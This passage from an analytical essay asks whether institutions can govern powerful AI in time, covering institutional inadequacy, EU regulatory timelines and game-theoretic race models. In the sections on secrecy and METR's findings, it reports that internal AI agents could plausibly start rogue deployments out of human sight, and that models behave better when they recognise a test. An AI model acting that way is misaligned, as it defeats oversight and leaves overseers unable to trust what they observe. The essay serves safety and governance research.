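One objection is that most officials will never need a donated organ or infant formula, but an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. They would therefore gain from preventing that outcome, so at least one of Yudkowsky's mechanisms should stop operating.

He and Soares partly agree. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also in the supplement, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would want a treaty "out of fear for their own lives". They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies. But a defender of the thesis can reply that this argument depends on leaders understanding the danger, and that the failure of information remains, because nobody can show a president what will follow from training a larger model as certainly as North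 Korea's leaders know what would follow if they launched a missile.

Fear for one's own life also motivates people less when they have little influence. Suppose a legislator believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a year spent on a safety bill would reduce this to 9.99%. The legislator's chance of death would fall by one in 10,000, in return for a year's work and perhaps a lost election. A president who could reduce the risk to 8% would cut their own chance of death by one in 50. The thesis therefore gives more reason to expect neglect from a legislature of hundreds than from a few heads of government who are convinced of the danger.

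Yudkowsky has a further reply, which is about habit and has little to do with incentives. In *Living in an Inadequate World* he remarks that most people won't go far outside their usual routine even when their own lives are at stake. This may be true of patients who ignore medical advice, but it is less clear that it applies to heads of government, who have staff whose job is to alert them to threats.

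### Whether successes count against the thesis

If each failure counts as confirming the thesis and each success counts as an exception, no evidence can count against it. Suppose institutions fail at 70% of important, solvable problems if the thesis is true and at 40% if it is false. Each failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the thesis by 1.75 (0.7/0.4), and each success halves them (0.3/0.6). Someone who starts out 50% confident in the thesis and then sees five failures and five successes should end at about 34%, but would end at about 94% if they set the successes aside as exceptions.

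Yudkowsky warns that people who look carelessly for inadequacy will find it everywhere, and that seeing the same thing wherever you look is "the same as being blind". One cynical explanation he rejects is that infants were dying because their parents did not really care about them. If that were true, few parents would have made extraordinary efforts, but some drove for hours every month to collect fish-oil formula from the hospital in Boston.

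A defender can therefore say that the thesis predicts successes as well as failures. Institutions should do well where the decision-makers gain from doing well, where they can see the results, and where someone has the authority to change the system. Anaesthesia fits this. Deaths fell by a factor of about a hundred after anaesthetists adopted common standards, and patients' lawsuits gave them a strong reason to follow those standards. Air travel seems to fit as well. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares praise the US aviation authorities, who investigate every crash in detail and keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. (They also cite Covid-19 as a disaster that taught governments too little.)

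This reply makes the thesis testable only if someone identifies the mechanisms before looking at the outcome. Almost every institution has some official with mixed incentives, so a determined pessimist can explain any failure afterwards. The treaty on CFCs is a harder case for the thesis, because many governments had to act together on a danger that most people could not see. Muehlhauser pointed to better methods, which include successes from the start. For example, Gary Libecap studied why people solve some global problems effectively and not others, and Cass Sunstein analyzed why the CFC treaty won wider support than the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

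### Whether the failures are a fair sample

Yudkowsky calls his opening example cherry-picked, and it has not held up well. He wrote that Japan's real output had been falling until 2013, when the Bank of Japan adopted a policy close to the one he favoured, and that it then grew by 2.3%. Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) found in official data that output had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession, and that growth of about 2.0% in 2013 did not noticeably change the trend. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the following decade.

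Barnett did not conclude that the bank had been wrong to create more money. A defender can also argue that inflation stayed low because the bank still did too little, so nobody has yet tried the policy Yudkowsky wanted. In that case his economic opinion could still be right, but an untested opinion cannot prove that an outsider knew better than the experts.

Institutions have made progress on other examples. Yudkowsky used to cite infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. They killed about 60,000 Americans a year, and hospitals could cut them by at least half with a five-item checklist. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43%, so he replaced the example with infant formula. The US regulator then approved the fish-oil product in that example in 2018. Wales introduced opt-out organ donation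 in 2015, and England followed in 2020. Anyone who cites only unsolved problems will keep dropping the ones that institutions eventually fix.

The defender's best answer is that some of the argument does not need a fair sample. One well-documented case of a missed cheap opportunity to save lives refutes the claim that society reliably takes them all, however the case was found. Yudkowsky says the main use of his analysis is probably to cure people of blind trust in institutions, and a few vivid failures are enough for that. But forecasting AI governance requires knowing how often institutions fail, which a handful of chosen cases cannot show.

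### What a forecast of powerful AI could add

None of this reasoning starts from a forecast about AI. Some early proponents had libertarian leanings, but their evidence came from hospitals, journals and a central bank. Someone who accepts the thesis should expect institutions to mishandle many problems in 2030 whether or not powerful AI is near. The thesis describes how well institutions usually perform, so it does not by itself predict that they will handle AI worse than usual.

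Expecting powerful AI strengthens the case for pessimism only if powerful AI would make these mechanisms worse. The information failure is the most likely to worsen. Developers know far more than officials about what their newest models can do, they have reasons to play down bad news, and experts disagree about what the evidence means. A legislator who hears one respected scientist warn of extinction and another dismiss the idea has trouble telling who is right, much as a used-car buyer has trouble telling a good car from a bad one.

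Bad equilibria could also become harder to escape. Muehlhauser compared an arms race to ice hockey as the economist Thomas Schelling described it, where players go without helmets to gain a slight advantage even though nearly all would vote for a rule requiring them. Rival governments have no equivalent of a hockey league to impose such a rule. If more capable AI is worth more to whoever gets it first, each side gives up a larger advantage by stopping alone as AI becomes more capable.

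More capable AI could widen or narrow the gap between decision-makers' interests and those of the people their decisions affect. Company heads and investors stand to gain more from it, while most of the people a disaster would harm have no part in the decisions. But if a disaster could also kill the decision-makers, they have a personal reason for caution that decision-makers in the infant formula case lacked.

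Powerful AI could also leave less time for the mechanisms to wear off. Hospitals took many years to adopt a five-item checklist, and a delay that long could outlast even a slow takeoff.

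## Speed and secrecy: can institutions see and act in time?

Patients died because the hospitals were slow to act, but the problem of infected central lines stayed roughly the same size in the meantime, so a hospital that adopted the checklist ten years late still benefited from it. If a danger grows while institutions deliberate, and nobody can undo it past a certain point, even an excellent rule may come too late to help.

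Either speed or secrecy alone can keep institutions from acting in time. A takeoff of a few months would be too fast for most legislatures to respond to even if every company published everything, and a takeoff of several years could still go unnoticed for a while if it began inside companies.

### When a response comes too late

Let W be the time from the first clear sign of danger to irreversible harm. In that time officials have to notice the sign (N), agree on what to do (A), pass a law (L) and enforce it (E). They may have done some of the work in advance, which saves them a time H. The response comes too late when

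N + A + L + E − H > W.

Suppose a government needs 3 months to notice a problem, 12 to agree on a response, 9 to legislate and 12 to enforce the law, or 36 in all. If it has 24 months to act, it will finish a year late. If an existing law saves it 18 months, it will finish six months early. With only 12 months to act, it would be six months late even with that law.

Here W starts when the evidence first exists, even if only a developer's staff can see it, so secrecy increases N by however long the evidence stays inside the company. An early arrival of powerful AI reduces H because there is less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff reduces W.

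These changes don't make officials less able or diligent, but a rule that takes effect after irreversible harm still counts as a weak response, because institutions usually have something in place in time to do some good.

### How long two European rules took

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, and the last of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems will apply in August 2028.

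The EU originally planned to apply most of these rules in August 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. National governments were also late in setting up the bodies that would supervise the law. Lawmakers cited both delays in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

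The omnibus also contained a much faster rule, a ban on AI systems that make sexualized images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make such images, which caused an international scandal. By January 12, Malaysia and Indonesia had become the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The EU opened a formal investigation on January 26 (Chan 2026, *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*). EU negotiators agreed on the ban on May 7, and the Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) traced it to the outrage over Grok. Companies had until December 2 to comply.

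| Stage | High-risk rules of the AI Act | Ban on sexualized deepfake systems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | First national blocks of Grok, January 2026 |
| Political agreement | After 32 months | After 4 months |
| Publication of the law | After 39 months | After 6 months |
| Rules apply | After 79 months (stand-alone systems) or 87 months (products) | After 11 months |

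The difference is larger than the table shows, because the figures for the AI Act leave out the time the Commission spent deciding to propose the Act.

The ban was quick partly because of circumstances that may not recur. The Commission had proposed the omnibus on November 19, 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), so negotiators had a bill at hand when the scandal broke. They were also in a hurry to postpone the high-risk rules before the August 2026 deadline. The AI Act already listed forbidden practices and set penalties for them, which is the kind of head start that H stands for.

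The European Parliament's final vote on the omnibus was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill, said in Parliament's press release on the vote that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". So lawmakers moved fast partly to delay other rules.

A government that already has the powers it needs can act without passing a new law. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok before the EU had opened its investigation. Legislatures have also passed emergency laws within weeks, usually when the danger was already obvious.

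### How fast the technology moves

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text. A base model has completed pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, falls as predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

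The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to publication. At the earlier rate, loss would fall by about 0.07 in that time. At the new rate, it would fall that much in five and a half months, slightly less time than the EU took to publish the deepfake ban after the Grok scandal.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates how much progress has sped up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

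The acceleration may also be temporary. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of ordinary research into practice all at once. If so, the steep fall comes from clearing that backlog, and the rate should drop again afterwards. gw offers this as the baseline that other explanations must improve on, without claiming to be certain of it.

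The length of software task that METR finds AI can complete, a separate measure, also shows faster progress. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but models from 2024 onwards suggest a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If models can do one-hour tasks when a government proposes a law, and the law takes 39 months to pass, then at the slower rate they would be able to do tasks of about 48 hours by the time it passes. At the faster rate, they would be able to do tasks of about 2,200 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

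OpenAI has produced 13 base models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, including an internal one, or about one every four months. At that rate, a legislature that takes 39 months to pass a law should expect about ten new base models from OpenAI alone in that time, and may have to change the law before passing it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, and the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations.

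None of these figures measures W itself. If the step from clear danger to irreversible harm requires a fixed amount of further progress, faster progress shortens the window in proportion. But the harm may also depend on steps that do not speed up, such as companies giving AI systems access to money, factories or weapons.

### Powerful AI is not the same as a short window

A forecast of highly capable AI by 2040 gives no reason to expect that governments will have too little time to act. If they started at the end of 2026 and took as long as the AI Act, 87 months including delays, they would finish in early 2034, almost six years before 2040. They might waste those years, but that would be a failure of institutions, not a shortage of time. Someone who also expects a fast takeoff in 2040 does have reason to expect too little time, but that reason comes from the takeoff forecast.

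The same evidence can shift the two forecasts by different amounts. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson considered METR's findings about AI-assisted AI research. Better AI had already roughly doubled the speed of research, so he became much more confident that AI would soon do all of it. He became only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress then accelerates until it produces superintelligence, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. The findings therefore shortened his estimate of the time to prepare more clearly than his estimate of the time to react.

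### A small team and a sudden leap

People in AI safety worried about short windows long before anyone could make such measurements. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a small team could find the right design and build an AI that improved itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought many groups would advance together, borrowing from one another, so no single project would get far ahead.

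If Yudkowsky's scenario came true, W would be close to zero. Officials would not know which team to watch, and any sign they saw would come too late for them to act. The only useful laws would be ones that already applied to everybody.

The part about the small team has not matched events. The leading developers are large, well-known companies that compete closely and release models frequently. Outsiders can follow some of their internal work. For example, gw roughly matched the bend in OpenAI's curve to public remarks by its president, Greg Brockman. A regulator who wants to know where powerful AI might appear can start with a short list of companies.

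It is still unclear whether Yudkowsky was right about self-improvement. AI does now speed up AI research, as he expected, but doubling the speed of research is far from overtaking the world within weeks. He also has a fair point that loss curves can predict little about abilities. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Loss could therefore fall smoothly while a dangerous ability appeared without warning.

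### What developers and governments can hide

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they release it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say that this internal deployment lasts weeks or months while staff test and adjust the model. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced.

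How much a six-week lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every three and a half months, the internal model can do tasks about 30% longer than the public model can. If it doubled every two weeks during a fast takeoff, the internal model could do tasks eight times as long, and the same six-week delay would leave regulators much further behind.

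Commercial confidentiality can hide a change in a company's pace of progress as well as a single model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The figures appeared on November 22, about nine months after the change of pace that Cotra and colleagues found in them. If a government took nine months to notice such a change and then acted as quickly as the EU did with its deepfake ban, it would need 20 months in all.

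Governments can hide capability too. A 2025 essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, suggests that officials could classify the core research if they came to see AI as a potential weapon. Classification hides a model from the public, foreign governments and often most legislators, but not from the officials who impose it. Those officials might then notice a new capability sooner, while the rest of the government and its allies took longer to agree. In some models of AI races, hidden capability also makes restraint between rivals harder to sustain.

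A developer may also fail to notice what its own models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, in a study summarized in METR's *Notes*, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

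### What METR found inside four companies

Much of the public evidence about internal deployment comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and described how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

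METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. People outside the companies would have had little chance of finding this out themselves, because the evidence was in models the public could not use and in the companies' own monitoring arrangements.

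The companies decided how much METR could tell the public. Any company could leave the exercise unannounced before it approved the use of its information, and the companies could redact what they had shared. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to those conclusions, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. A commenter under the summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

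I would expect that this makes the published picture too favourable, if it distorts it at all.

The report's findings were also about two months old when it came out, because the assessment had ended on March 16. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every three and a half months, AI could by then do tasks about 50% longer than those METR had assessed.

### How outsiders find out

Once a company releases a model, its users find many of the problems. Grok's users and victims made the scandal public, and two governments acted before any evaluator had to ask xAI for access. Relying on users to find problems works well for harms that appear in ordinary use but badly for a danger that exists only inside the company, such as agents that evade monitoring while they do research.

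Staff can reveal some of those dangers. In a 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They also said that whistleblower laws protected them too little, because much of what worried them was not illegal. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

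SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. In the EU, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Maheshwari and colleagues say that the Code and SB 53 both require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them.

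These rules help regulators find out sooner, but they rely on companies to assess themselves honestly and on regulators to understand what they receive. If a company keeps a model internal for six weeks before release, the model could be on sale before California receives a quarterly summary.

Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss figures, Kaplan published Anthropic's in response, noting that developers rarely share such data. Officials can also ask companies for information. The essay on government control of AGI describes a few officials visiting each company to follow its progress informally, and they could use export laws if it refused. Its author, who claims no legal expertise, thinks a company could hide from a determined government only if takeoff were quite fast.

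### Which forecasts warrant more pessimism

The clearest reason to expect weak governance is the forecast that AI will soon take over AI research inside the companies and improve within months. That would leave little time to prepare or react, and the most important evidence would be in models that outsiders cannot use. The EU's deepfake ban would have come too late if governments had only six months to act, even though legislators had a bill and an existing law to build on. With so little time, governments would have to rely on powers they already had.

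If powerful AI arrives by 2029 but then improves over several years, the case for pessimism is weaker. An 11-month amendment would easily fit in that time, but a new law on the scale of the AI Act might not. Governments that pass a general law now could amend it later, so they would be much better placed to respond in time than governments that wait. Speed and secrecy give someone who shares the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050 no reason to expect a weak response, unless they also expect the final stage to be sudden or hidden.

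The forecasters in Patel's debate disagree about how likely an explosion in capability is. Erdil puts the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. If an explosion raises the chance of a weak response by 30 percentage points, the figure used for a fast takeoff in the invented example above, Erdil's estimate would add three to six points to the overall chance of a weak response, and Kokotajlo's would add more than 15.

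## Race pressure in theory: when higher stakes speed a race and when they stop it

A developer that has plenty of time and understands the danger may still refuse to slow down, because a rival might not slow down either. Expecting powerful AI could affect this pressure by raising the stakes. Developers would have reason to race harder because powerful AI would be a larger prize than today's systems, but also reason to hold back because its failure could do more harm. Economists and game theorists have reached opposite conclusions about which effect is stronger, and a simple game shows why.

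### One prize and one shared disaster

Two players each choose whether to race or be careful, without knowing the other's choice. The prize is worth 100. A lone racer takes all of it, and otherwise the players split it. If either player races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and inflicts a further loss of D on each player. A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × 100 − 0.2D, or 80 − 0.2D.

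| A player's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player is careful | 50 | −0.2D |
| Player races | 80 − 0.2D | 40 − 0.2D |

If the rival races, the player faces an expected loss of 0.2D whether or not it races too, so racing is better by 40 whatever the size of D. If the rival is careful, racing adds 30 to the player's expected winnings but also creates the expected loss of 0.2D, so care is better once D exceeds 150.

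When D is below 150, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. When D is above 150, mutual care and mutual racing are both stable. At a D of 200, two careful players get 50 each and two racers get 0 each on average, but if only one racer switched to being careful, that player would get −40.

A larger disaster cost, D, still helps in this game, because it makes a player willing to be careful with less confidence that the rival will be. When D is 200, a player should be careful only if the rival is at least 80% likely to be careful too, but when D is 1,000, a 19% chance is enough.

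### When each racer adds to the danger

Suppose instead that each racer adds a separate 20% risk, so that two racers create a 40% risk. When both race, each racer expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4D, or 30 − 0.4D, while a careful player facing a racer still expects −0.2D. Being careful is therefore the better response to a racer when D exceeds 150, the same threshold as before. Above that threshold, being careful is best whatever the rival does, so neither player needs to trust the other.

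How much danger a second reckless project adds is partly a technical question. It would add a lot if each project might independently lose control of its own system, but little if the first were already almost certain to cause a disaster.

In both versions, the threshold for a prize of B is a disaster cost of 1.5B. A forecast of powerful AI raises both the prize and the disaster cost, so it does not by itself show whether a race becomes more likely. Suppose the prize is 100 and the disaster cost is 200. If the forecast multiplies both by ten, the players' choices stay the same. If both rise to 1,000, the players have a new reason to race, because the threshold is now 1,500. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the disaster cost to 5,000, mutual care becomes easier to reach than it was.

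The threshold also depends on the probability of disaster. If racing brings a risk q, the threshold is 1/(2q) − 1 times the prize, which is nine times the prize at a 5% risk and a quarter of it at 40%. Two players who agree on the prize and the cost of a disaster can therefore still act differently if they disagree about the risk. Suppose a disaster would cost five times the prize. A player who puts the risk at 5% will race whatever the other does. A rival who puts it at 20% would prefer that both held back. If the risk is the same however many race, the rival's best reply is still to race, so one confident player is enough to start the race. If each racer adds separately to the danger, the rival stays out.

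### A dilemma or a problem of trust

The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual argument for racing, which it summarizes as the claim that if we don't build powerful AI, the other side will, and that would be worse. On this argument, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, worked out when that holds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. One of them is certain to arrive first, which pays W, while arriving second pays L. Let x be the chance that a baseline country arrives first against an accelerating one, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

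(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating against a rival that does not. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and x is 25%, that gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20. If the cost is below 20, both countries accelerate. If it is above 20, mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, as in the first version of the game above, because Abraham and colleagues also assume that one accelerating country is enough to bring the whole cost. They acknowledge that the countries' strategies could change if a second accelerating country raised the risk further.

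The distinction affects what a government should try to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone changes the payoffs. If mutual restraint is stable, each side mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back, which inspections could supply. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls a race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for this reason. It argues that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise concludes that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

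Abraham and colleagues also consider how soon the prize might arrive. In this version, each country keeps to one programme over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and each country then collects an ordinary return from its AI. Restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(W − L) − c] < C − F,

where C is the return per round when both countries hold back, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone.

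Suppose the gain from moving first exceeds the loss from disaster by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it yields at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, restraint must yield at least 10 more. If the loss is instead larger by 10, a higher chance of AGI makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint is then stable even if accelerating yields up to 1.1 more per round at a 10% chance, or up to 10 more at 50%. Expecting AGI sooner therefore gives more weight to whichever is larger, the gain or the loss, but does not determine which is larger.

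### Cutting safety by degrees

A developer can also race a little by dropping some of its safety work. In the best-known model of this kind, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of several teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity", which measures how bad it is to lose compared with how bad a disaster is.

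Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up could win by cutting its own to just below s − Δ. Winning this way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can be fully safe if e is 0.2, but if e is 0.5 it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster.

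Raising the cost of disaster lowers e, because losing then looks better by comparison. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, e is 100/(100 + D). With two teams and μ equal to 1, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives these average risks:

| Disaster cost D, for a prize of 100 | Enmity e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 300 | 0.25 | 23% |

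Making both the prize and the harm from a disaster ten times larger doesn't change e, so the risk stays the same. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With e at 1, it would be 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

Sharing the prize also lowers e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge by each team to give away part of any enormous profit if it wins. If the teams valued the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of half would cut e from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk from 42% to 23%. Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, so here too greater danger favours cooperation. But a firm that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to break its pledge.

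### Why a shared disaster might deter nobody

The finance researcher David Tan reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who could each deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I, and with probability π the system is safe and produces value V. The follower receives a share S of that value, which Tan puts at about zero. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs both players D. The payoffs are

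leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and the follower gains nothing. When D is 100, the leader expects 50 and the follower −20. When D is 1,000, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Leading is better by 70 in both cases, so a player deploys even when it expects a loss.

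Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, leading beats following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 37.5 if D is 100, or 262.5 if D is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without making anybody more cautious. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not strike first survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

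The disaster cost D can even speed the race if each player thinks itself the safer one. Both can act on this belief, though they cannot both be right. A player who puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains an extra 0.1 × D by going first, which is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000.

Tan therefore predicts that limited disasters will not deter the race, because they only raise the players' estimate of D. They would matter if they led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by giving the follower part of the prize. In the example with D at 100, giving the follower 40% would raise the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. A penalty of 200 on the leader alone would have the same effect, but that is twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no company could post that much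 collateral.

These results depend on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the follower's rival deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster, as in the right-hand column of the opening game's table, where D also cancels. If neither player deployed, each would get zero, which is far better than −130. Tan recognizes this, explaining that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region applies once a player takes the opponent's acceleration as given. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, Tan would expect the leader to weigh the disaster cost again.

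### Racing, pacing and the size of the hazard

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing). The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a constant speed g that is less than 1. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster threatens, is zero until the frontier passes the threshold. A hazard of 0.5 that lasts for one unit of time gives a 39% chance of disaster. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

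A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that raises its capability by a tenth of a unit increases its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Both firms discount future profit at rate r.

To see when restraint pays, start with two equal firms exactly at the safety threshold, and suppose that the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above it. If both firms pace, which here means moving at speed g so that they stay on the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. A profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k), so joint pacing is worth

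1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, and joint racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing pays at least as well when its denominator is no larger, which requires

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, the condition holds when the hazard is at least 0.5. Joint pacing is worth 0.4 whatever the hazard, while joint racing is worth 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3 and 0.345 at 0.9.

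That calculation compares two cases in which the firms act alike, so it does not show whether one firm would deviate alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for that question, and the lower one is also (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement and races sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much. If firms earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing, each will therefore break the arrangement. Above the lower cutoff, the prospect that the rival will race in response can keep both firms pacing.

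The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing can also last. If its rival always races, a leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard by pacing while the rival catches up, but it loses (1 − g)α by giving up its own growth. Each firm loses less when both slow, because it also escapes the harm from the other's progress. Between the cutoffs, the firms may therefore settle into either racing or pacing. Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

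The last column below anticipates Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress. It applies their formula to the same numbers.

| Hazard | Value of joint racing (joint pacing = 0.4) | What can last | Longest hidden lead time that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing | Any length |

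As in the simpler games, multiplying all profits by ten does not change the firms' behavior, because a disaster would cost them those same future profits. Their behavior depends on how steeply profits rise with capability compared with the hazard.

A forecast that AI will speed up AI research does change the calculation, because restraint would mean giving up more growth. If the firms' top speed doubled while safety research did not speed up, the cutoffs in the example would triple, from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3. If safety research also doubled in speed, the cutoffs would only double. Someone with this forecast should therefore expect pacing to be harder to sustain, unless the hazard rises by at least as much as the cutoffs.

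Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may race forever if it starts far past the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the danger would continue during the pause.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh model internal deployment by assuming that a firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for that long before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gains.

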